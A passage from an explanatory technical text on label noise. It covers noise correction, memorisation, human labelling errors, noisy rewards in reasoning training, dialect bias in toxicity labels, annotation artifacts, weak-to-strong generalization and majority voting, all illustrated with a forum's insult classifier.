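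*Backward correction* changes the loss instead, using the inverse of the matrix. For a comment recorded as an insult, the corrected loss is 1.46 times the ordinary loss for "insult" minus 0.46 times the ordinary loss for "not an insult". For a comment recorded as harmless, it is 1.08 times the loss for "not an insult" minus 0.08 times the loss for "insult". A real insult gets the right label 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, and averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions gives exactly the ordinary loss for "insult". *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that a similar loss built from known flip rates has the same best model as the original loss on perfect labels. However, as $r_0 + r_1$ approaches 1, the multipliers grow and training becomes erratic.

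Labellers' agreement with one another also contains information about the matrix. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, work this out for several cases. In the simplest, two labellers choose between two equally common answers and each is wrong with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$. If they agree on 82% of items, $p$ must be 10%. (It could also be 90%, but the method assumes that labellers are right more than half the time.) For $C$ equally common categories, and errors spread evenly over them, the formula is

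$$p = \left(1 - \tfrac1C\right)\left(1 - \sqrt{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

The main version of the method makes strong assumptions: all labellers have the same matrix, the share of each category is known, and the matrix is symmetric. For a yes-or-no question, symmetry means that $r_0$ equals $r_1$, the only case where a threshold of one half needs no correction. The method also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If three labellers all miss the same sarcastic comment, they agree perfectly, and a method that infers accuracy from agreement would rate them as more accurate.

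### Memorising the mistakes

Everything so far assumed unlimited labels, but with only a few per item, a large network can memorise the mistakes. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in a training set random labels, and standard image networks still learned to reproduce nearly all of those labels. The pictures contained no clue to the labels, so the networks must have memorised them. The result surprised many researchers at the time but is no longer disputed.

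Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual labelling mistakes. Thousands of comments that contain "idiot" push the same parameters in the same direction, while randomly mislabelled comments push in different directions. The early steps of gradient descent therefore mostly reduce the loss on correctly labelled comments. Once that loss is low, most of the remaining loss comes from the mistakes, and with further training the network memorises them.

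Stopping training early helps to keep the model from memorising random labelling mistakes. This works even if the validation labels contain random mistakes too. Memorising mistakes in the training set doesn't help the model predict unrelated mistakes in the validation set, so the validation loss still starts to rise, and the data scientist can use that rise to decide when to stop.

Gala warns that the literature on how well classifiers withstand wrong labels looks contradictory, for several reasons. Adding wrongly labelled items to a large, clean collection does much less harm than replacing clean labels with wrong ones. Results also depend on the pattern of the errors, when training stops, and whether the network starts from scratch or has already been trained on other data. Such pretraining "helps a lot", which should help a forum that builds its classifier on BERT. A more drastic option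 in the slides is to leave a pretrained network unchanged and fit only a simple classifier to its outputs, so that few parameters are available to memorise wrong labels.

### Real mistakes by real people

Researchers tested many of these methods by taking a dataset with good labels, flipping some at chosen rates, and measuring how well each method performed. To find out whether human errors behave the same way as these artificial ones, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected new labels for CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck.

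Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of the 50,000 training pictures, earning three cents for every ten pictures, plus bonuses for those who did a lot of them. The researchers didn't use the original labels to approve or reject anyone's work. Measured against those labels, between 17% and 18% of the individual answers were wrong. A majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. The researchers also made a deliberately bad set by using a wrong answer wherever at least one of the three workers had given one, and 40.21% of its labels were wrong.

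These figures suggest that the mistakes weren't spread evenly across the pictures. If the workers had erred independently and equally often on every picture, two or more would have been wrong on about 8.3% of the pictures, so the majority vote would have been wrong on at most that share.

In CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, each picture was labelled by one worker, who chose one of 20 broad groups and then a category within it. The group was wrong for 25.60% of the pictures and the category for 40.20%. Some of these errors are debatable. When a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to answer "man".

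Wei and colleagues then tested whether a transition matrix can describe the human errors. If it can, workers should mislabel all kinds of deer at the same rates and in the same ways. They sorted the pictures in each category into five groups of similar-looking ones and compared the errors across groups, then did the same with artificial errors drawn from the overall matrix. Only the human errors differed noticeably between groups. They report a probability of around $10^{-36}$ that such a difference would arise by chance. That probably overstates the certainty, since the test used ten altered versions of the same pictures, but their charts also show the difference clearly.

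They also trained the same network on both kinds of errors, using ordinary cross-entropy. With the original labels, it classified 92.9% of the test pictures correctly.

| Labels used for CIFAR-10 | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker's answer | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Worst answer | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

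With 9% of the labels wrong, artificial errors lowered accuracy by less than one point, and human errors lowered it by about five. The network also memorised the human mistakes more readily. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous pictures. A deer that looks like a horse and is labelled "horse" fits the general pattern for horses fairly well, so the network can learn the mistake early in training, and stopping training early gives less protection.

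Tests with artificial errors probably overstate how well a model tolerates wrong labels. Forward correction raised accuracy with the worst labels only from 77.7% to 79.8%. Bucarelli and colleagues' agreement method reached 74.1% on the same three-worker labels, against 73.6% for a majority vote. On pictures of rubbish with artificial labelling errors, the agreement method beat the majority vote by more than five points.

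Some methods still performed well on human labels. Divide-Mix, which looks for suspicious labels and treats those items as unlabelled, reached 92.6% accuracy when trained on the worst human labels, almost the same as on artificial ones. It also uses two networks and altered copies of the pictures, so its handling of labels may not fully explain this result. On CIFAR-100, the gap between human and artificial errors was only 1.2 points for ordinary training, and a few methods did slightly better with human errors.

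The forum's labelling errors will probably depend on the comment. Labellers might miss open abuse 2% of the time and sarcasm 60% of the time. With $r_0$ still at 0.05, a sarcastic comment that is certainly an insult would get a prediction of 0.40, while an openly rude comment with a 60% chance of being one would get 0.61. No threshold can correct this ranking, because any threshold that flags the sarcastic comment also flags the less certain one. Because a model can recognise sarcasm, it can learn the pattern in these errors, which are no longer random.

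### Wrong answers in reasoning training

Labelling mistakes can also occur in reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve language models' reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, for instance in mathematics. A program compares each final answer with a recorded answer, which serves as the label and can be wrong. The program gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

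*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives a formula for random errors here that is the same as the forum's. If the program rewards wrong solutions at rate $r_0$ and rejects right ones at rate $r_1$, the expected reward is $r_0$ plus $(1 - r_0 - r_1)$ times the correct reward. Comparing each solution with the group's average removes the first term and leaves the correct signal multiplied by $1 - r_0 - r_1$. According to the survey, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows down while this factor is positive, stops at zero and goes backwards below zero. Experiments on writing code agreed, though it mattered somewhat which mistake was more common. With the factor at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful rewards, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

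Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short Python tasks. They reversed every test result for a random share of the groups of solutions. Reversing 20% of the groups left the final score within one point of clean training, though the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. They drew new random errors each round, so a task with reversed results in one round probably had correct ones in the next.

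A wrong answer in the answer key stays there throughout training, so the program rewards the same mistake each time the model makes it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong answer can mislead the model only if the model sometimes produces it, whereas in ordinary classification every wrong label adds to the loss. If the key lists 7,312 and none of eight attempts gives that number, all eight score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

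Mislabelled problems can lower a model's test scores even when the model learns nothing from them. When Yang and colleagues labelled a tenth of 800 problems with answers that the model would practically never produce, it averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests. When they did this to half the problems, it averaged 36.1%.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang disputed earlier reports that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They re-examined a dataset from one of those studies, in which every answer was supposedly wrong, and found that eight of the 20 answers they sampled were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and the checking program had sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because it was in a different format. They used language models and manual checks to remove 16.4%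 of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on either right or wrong answers. Training on wrong answers gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower, depending on the test, and was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format. The drop in scores grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. All the wrong answers had come from the model itself before this training, so they were mistakes it already tended to make, and it earned far more reward on them than on the correct answers.

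Gupta and Joshi argue that "good enough" and "destructive" do not contradict each other, because Plesner and colleagues studied random reversals, while Zhu and Kang studied fixed answers that match the model's own errors. This seems right, since errors that are random each round partly cancel out over many rounds, while fixed errors add up.

That explanation doesn't fit the results of *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026). This study also used the model's own mistakes, replacing correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most of the models did about as well as with no wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, started to do worse at 50%.

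The two studies differ mostly in their baselines: Zhu and Kang compare against a model trained on correct answers, while Rahman and colleagues compare against the model before training. When Rahman and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on eight problems with correct answers, its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by about 30 points. Zhu and Kang found that training with half the answers wrong lowered scores on the same test by a little over three points. A model that gained 27 points instead of 30 could therefore count as damaged in one study and robust in the other. Even Zhu and Kang's model trained entirely on wrong answers did better than the untrained one with a single attempt at each problem, though it did worse, by up to 6.1 points, with several attempts.

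Zhu and Kang's complaint that some answers marked "wrong" are actually right could also apply to the April study. When the key is faulty, the "wrong" answer that a capable model gives most often may well be correct. Rahman and colleagues limited this risk by keeping only problems on which the model matched the key at least once in 16 attempts.

The April study also compared different models, whereas Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments used only one. Llama's rewards in mathematics rose almost equally fast however many of the answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between models to earlier training. A Llama model that first received extra training on mathematical text and worked solutions improved substantially with 70% of the answers wrong. Such comparisons are rare. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that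 train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

Yang and colleagues found a pattern similar to one seen earlier in image networks. When half the recorded answers were wrong, the model's accuracy at first rose equally on problems with right and wrong recorded answers, and only later fell behind on those with wrong ones. They used this pattern to correct recorded answers during training. When the model's most common answer to a problem stayed the same and became more common, they replaced the recorded answer with it. In the run with half the recorded answers out of the model's reach, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method can work only where the model already leans towards the right answer.

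Zhu and Kang also tested human mistakes. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Across five much larger models, training on the original queries gave scores 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. They also tried a forward correction designed for this kind of training, which assumes that errors are random. Models that used it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected queries.

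## Does a model copy its labellers' consistent mistakes, or can it outgrow them?

A *systematic labelling error* is a wrong label that recurs on items with some recognisable feature. Labellers make such errors when they regularly miss sarcasm or mistake an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness. Extra labels help to cancel out random errors, but a systematic error is a pattern like any other, so the model learns it more accurately with more labels.

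Suppose some forum members write in a dialect that few of the labellers speak, and the labellers flag 40% of these members' harmless comments as insults. A model that recognises the dialect, but can't tell which of the comments labellers will object to, converges on 0.4 for all of them. With a threshold of one half it flags none, so it does better than its labellers. If the labellers flag 60%, the model converges on 0.6 and flags every one, so it does worse than they do. (The threshold of 0.2 that suited the moderators' queue would flag all the comments in both cases.)

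If labellers wrongly flag a certain kind of comment 60% of the time, more data makes the model more likely to learn the mistake. With only ten of these comments in the training set, there is about a one-in-six chance that fewer than half have the wrong label, and the model may then learn the right answer by luck. With 1,000 comments, the chance is below one in a billion. Majority voting doesn't help either. If three labellers decide independently, the majority wrongly flags a comment 65% of the time.

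A more capable model can also do more harm. Suppose a tenth of harmless comments are in the dialect and the labellers make no other mistakes. A model too simple to recognise the dialect would give every harmless comment a score of about 0.06 and flag none of them.

### Tweets in African American English

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect common among African Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One had 24,783 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other had about 100,000, with labels including "abusive" and "hateful". The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and found that African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive"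 in the larger one.

These correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate speech database, and such a search could pick up different sorts of tweets in different dialects.

They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the labellers had not marked "offensive", the first classifier wrongly gave that label to 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the corresponding rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The first classifier agreed with the labels on 94.3% of the African American English tweets and 87.5% of the others, presumably because so many of the African American English tweets were already labelled "offensive".

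The bias carried over to tweets from outside the training collections. On 56 million such tweets, the first classifier gave those in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being "offensive", compared with 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. On tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the figures were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. For these comparisons, Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

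An experiment with new labellers gives better evidence that the labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk judge 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text answered that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among those shown the dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider race. The experiment shows that the same tweet can get a different label when labellers know more about who wrote it. It can't establish which answers were right because, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

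Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and also found racial bias in all five. The labellers' attitudes seem to affect their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The labellers' race made no difference to their ratings of these posts.

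### Retests on newer models

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion-detection models on 875 tweets, about half of them with many features of African American English. White readers may take a phrase like "You're a fool" as an insult, they note, but it is often banter among African Americans. Three African American speakers of the dialect decided the correct labels for the dialect tweets. SpanEmo, a popular model built on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 60% of those tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in the dialect tweets as in the others, and missed joy four times as often. On most emotions, the better models agreed more with nine labellers who didn't speak the dialect than with the three who did. The sample is small, though, and only one or two people labelled each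 dialect tweet.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used moderation model, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average.

The evidence on *reward models*, which developers train on human comparisons to score chatbot answers, is more mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite questions and answers in African American English. Seventeen reward models picked the better of two answers about four percentage points less often than with the original text, and all 17 gave the rewritten answers lower scores. But speakers of the dialect rated part of this software's output as only moderately natural, so some of the drop may reflect odd phrasing. On pairs of texts that people had written, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher,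 and two showed no clear difference.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models still associated tweets in the dialect with more negative traits, especially when given two versions together. For some traits, naming the dialect made the bias worse, the opposite of what happened with the human labellers in 2019.

Better definitions may not fix such errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates in which only the group mentioned changes. This measures the effect of the target, not of dialect. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers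 sex didn't close this gap, which is similar to one reported in 2021 for classifiers built on BERT. In a test on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

Newer models often have biases like those of older models, but these tests don't show where the biases came from. Current language models learn from text and several kinds of human feedback, any of which could contain the same associations. The 2019 studies are more informative about labels because the researchers trained the classifiers themselves and knew which labels they used.

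### The habits of people who write examples

Some projects ask people to write the items as well as label them. The model can then learn the writers' habits instead of the task, even if every label is right.

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, might be true, or can't be. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the sentences the workers had written. It got 67.0% right, though the task should be close to impossible without the captions. Always choosing the most common answer would have got 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, the classifier got about 53%.

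The writers had taken shortcuts. Many used a word such as "nobody" or "never" to contradict a caption. They often removed details to write a sentence that had to be true, and added a reason or purpose to write one that might be true. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which used a caption about two dogs running through a field. The sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" for a sentence that had to be true and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for one that might be. The words "animal" and "outdoors" became strong clues that a sentence was true.

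Models that could read both sentences also seem to have relied on these clues. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues tested got 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, with 93.4% on the examples that the simple classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy examples may not fix this, because it can create new clues. If a project removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a clue that an example belongs to one of the other two categories.

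Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied how the individual people who write a dataset's examples affect the model trained on them. When they gave BERT each writer's identity along with the example, its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also often identify an example's writer from the text alone. On OpenBookQA questions by people whose work was not in the training set, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size.

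The new writers' questions might simply have been harder. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and a second question set, but hardly changed in MultiNLI. MultiNLI has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, while OpenBookQA has fewer than 5,500 by 84 people. A larger and more varied group of writers therefore seems to help, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

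*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again found that "not", "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradictions in SNLI. Its training method gives less weight to examples whose label can be guessed from the second sentence alone, but this raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. Replacing the human writers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on model-written examples could still guess many of the labels from the second sentence. Those classifiers did better on examples by other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares patterns of its own.

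### Separating the sources of error

A forum that wants to correct a systematic error first has to find it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from survey research and psychological testing. They express a labeller's tendency to give the correct answer as a sum:

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$\mu_j$ is the true label of item $j$, $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the lasting habits of labeller $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever affects that labeller on occasion $t$, such as tiredness. The formula $1/(1+e^{-Y^*})$ converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the sum is 2 for an average labeller and an easy comment, which gives an 88% chance of a correct answer. If sarcasm lowers the sum by 1.5, the chance falls to 62%. A labeller's tendency to read too literally might lower the sum by another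 1, reducing the chance to 38%.

This version assumes one true label per item. Chew and colleagues also add a term $\delta_{ij}$ to $\mu_j$, which allows each labeller to have their own stable interpretation. An answer is then an error only if it differs from that labeller's interpretation.

Separating these terms requires an unusual amount of labelling. Several people have to label the same items to distinguish a difficult batch from a careless labeller, and they have to judge those items more than once to distinguish a lapse from a settled opinion. Chew and colleagues found a suitable dataset, in which four labellers labelled 500 natural language inference items and explained each answer. Two months later, the labellers judged everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

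When an error was defined as disagreeing with the consensus, errors varied more between items than between labellers (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When it was defined as rejecting one's own earlier answer, nearly all the variation was between labellers (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single truth does.

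Their own test supports this less clearly than they suggest. They had proposed that individual interpretations would produce large differences between the people who gave the answers and between particular pairs of people, relative to the differences between items. When they analysed who accepted whose answers, the variances were 0.02 for the people who gave the answers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strictly people judged. Four people are also very few for estimating how much labellers in general differ.

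A more basic limit for the forum is that, in the single-truth version of the method, Chew and colleagues take the consensus as the true label. If most labellers flag a harmless comment in an unfamiliar dialect as an insult, the method accepts that label and counts the few who understood the comment as mistaken. Repeating the labelling with the same kind of people wouldn't reveal the error.

### Strong models with weak teachers

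In some experiments, though, models do better than the source of their labels, even when the labelling errors aren't random. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small language models as stand-ins for people to investigate whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new items. A much larger pretrained model, the student, then learned from the teacher's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the "ceiling". The *performance gap recovered* is

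$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one test on images, the teacher's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the student's ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, which is a PGR of 42%. A smaller student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. PGR is measured against each student's own ceiling, so a less accurate student can have a higher PGR.

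The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
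| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The confidence method adds a loss term that favours the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

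Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training should produce a perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero. Their students showed signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes, even before it had seen all the training items once. On language tasks, using correct labels to choose when to stop training gave a PGR 10 points higher than using the teacher's labels. Unlike validation labels with random errors, the teacher's labels are a poor guide to when to stop, because a student that copies the teacher's mistakes scores better on them.

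They also tested directly whether the kind of error matters, using school science questions. In one version, the teacher used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could easily reproduce its mistakes. The student hardly improved on this teacher. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's, and the student became far more accurate than the labels it learned from. When they added random flips to the teacher's labels, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which brought it back to roughly the teacher's original accuracy.

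Burns and colleagues removed nearly all the benefit with an even simpler change: they added to each question a sentence that gave the teacher's answer. Average PGR with ordinary training fell from around 20% to 0.2%, because the student could now predict the label by reading it. They worry that future models will find human mistakes just as easy to predict, because those models will have learned so much about what people say. The students in their experiments had learned from a great deal of human writing but had little practice at imitating small language models.

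### When the student corrects its teacher

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement over its teacher to its *misfit*, which is how far its predictions are from the teacher's. Suppose two comments each have a true probability of 0.2 of being an insult, and the teacher labels them 0.1 and 0.5. The student's earlier training makes it treat the two comments as the same, so it has to give both the same probability. With squared loss, the best fit to the teacher's labels is their mean, 0.3. The teacher's average squared error is 0.05 and the student's is 0.01. The difference, 0.04, equals the misfit, measured as the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's.

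The student improves here because it can't reproduce the teacher's inconsistency. It still gives 0.3 where the truth is 0.2, because the teacher's predictions are too high on average and the student can't detect that from the labels. The improvement also depends on the two comments really being alike. If their true probabilities were 0.1 and 0.5, giving both 0.3 would make the student worse than its teacher.

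In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a similar link under weaker assumptions. They find that a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it is close to the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly an average over possible versions of the teacher. Averaging removes mistakes that only some versions make, but not those they all share. In their experiments, students also did better with a version of cross-entropy that swaps the roles of prediction and label, which makes training less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty.

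The student need not be larger than the teacher to improve on it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains how a student with the same capacity and training rule can benefit from having only a limited number of the teacher's labels, because they are too few to reproduce the teacher exactly. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove for a simple image network that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects labels early in training but can lose the benefit if training goes on too long. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in much larger models.

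*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers that have learned a misleading clue because one group was rare in their training data. In its mathematical model, the student gains more when it represents the items differently from the teacher. The gain is largest when the rare group's share is about the same in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labels, provided the teacher labels enough items. Because these results come from simplified models, they are a better guide to which factors matter than to how much a real classifier would gain.

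### How much prior knowledge is enough?

A rough calculation applies this to the forum. Suppose that, for harmless comments in the dialect, BERT's earlier training counts for as much as $k$ correct labels. The forum adds $n$ such comments, and the labellers wrongly flag a share $s$ of them. The model's prediction is then

$$\hat p = \frac{s\,n}{n+k}$$

If $s$ is below one half, the prediction never reaches one half. If $s$ is higher, the prediction passes one half once $n$ exceeds $k/(2s-1)$. With $k$ at 20 and $s$ at 0.6, the prediction is 0.43 after 50 comments, 0.50 after 100 and 0.59 after 1,000. Real networks don't combine evidence this neatly, but the calculation shows how a model can be more accurate than its labellers at first and copy their mistakes later.

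Prior knowledge helps only if it is correct. Suppose the earlier training has instead linked the dialect with anger, as the results of Dorn and colleagues suggest it might, and that this link carries as much weight as 20 wrong labels. If the labellers flag only 40% of the harmless comments, the model will still flag all of them until it has trained on 100 labelled examples. More labels would help in this case, because most of them are right.

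For a model to outgrow its labellers' mistakes, the mistakes also have to be hard to predict from the comment. If labellers misjudge comments when they are tired, the model can't predict those mistakes from the text, so it can average them out. Mistakes about comments in a particular dialect are about the worst case, because a language model recognises a dialect easily. The same problem arises with any taste that most labellers share, such as a liking for flattering answers.

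The forum can make the mistakes less consistent by changing who does the labelling. If people who know the dialect wrongly flag 10% of its harmless comments and everyone else flags 60%, fewer than half of the answers on those comments will be wrong once people who know the dialect give more than a fifth of them. The forum would have to train on the individual answers, because the other labellers could still outvote them if each comment were decided by majority. It would also have to recruit people for their knowledge of the dialect, because *Annotators with Attitudes* found that a labeller's race alone made no difference.

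## When labellers disagree, whose answer does the model learn?

Suppose seven of ten labellers call a comment an insult. The other three may have disagreed for any of four reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Cause of disagreement | Would the same person repeat the answer next week? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Probably not | More labels per comment |
| Unclear comment | Perhaps not | Showing more of the thread |
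| Unclear instructions | Probably, once they have settled on a reading | Better instructions |
| Differing values | Yes | Only recruiting people who think alike |

In some tasks, labellers disagree for reasons unrelated to their values. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) lists sources of disagreement about the shapes of galaxies: labellers' errors, faults in the interface, an imprecise labelling scheme, ambiguity and difficult pictures.

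Careful people often disagree about what counts as an insult or prejudice. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected sexism labels for 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect. Every labeller got at least 95% of the hidden test questions right, and on average they repeated their own earlier answers 93.4% of the time. Yet one Moroccan labeller called 33.2% of the comments sexist and another 55.3%. Carelessness can't easily explain a gap that large. The test questions were all clear cases, so they couldn't show how each person judged borderline comments.

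In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) checked more directly whether labellers disagreed because some had misread the post. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers, who also highlighted the words that decided their choice. On posts where the labellers were split between hate speech and offensive, 58.2% of the pairs of labellers who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words. So most of these pairs had probably noticed the same thing and judged it differently. An unclear definition of hate speech could explain this just as well as a difference in values.

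### What a majority vote does to the numbers

Suppose 70% of all possible labellers would call a comment an insult, and the forum picks three at random. The majority is for "insult" if all three choose it or exactly two do:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

With five labellers the figure is 0.84. A model trained with cross-entropy on the majority labels converges on these numbers instead of 0.7.

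| Share who would answer "insult" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A majority vote gives the forum what it wants if the labellers agree on the answer and differ only because of slips. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. But if three in ten people really do find the comment acceptable, the majority label will usually leave out their view, and hiring more labellers makes that more likely.

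A forum that flags every comment scoring above 0.5 makes the same decisions either way, because no score crosses 0.5, but decisions at its other thresholds can change. A comment that 30% of people find insulting should go to the moderators, whose queue has a threshold of 0.2. With five labellers per comment, the model gives it 0.16, so the moderators never see it. A comment that 80% find insulting should fall below the bot's threshold of 0.9 for warning the writer, but the model gives it 0.94, so the bot sends a warning.

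### Working out who is reliable

A majority vote also counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who were working on errors in clinical records, published a way to estimate the labellers' reliability and the correct labels together, without an answer key. The example below has seven comments and five labellers.

| Comment | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
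|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | insult |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | insult |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | insult |
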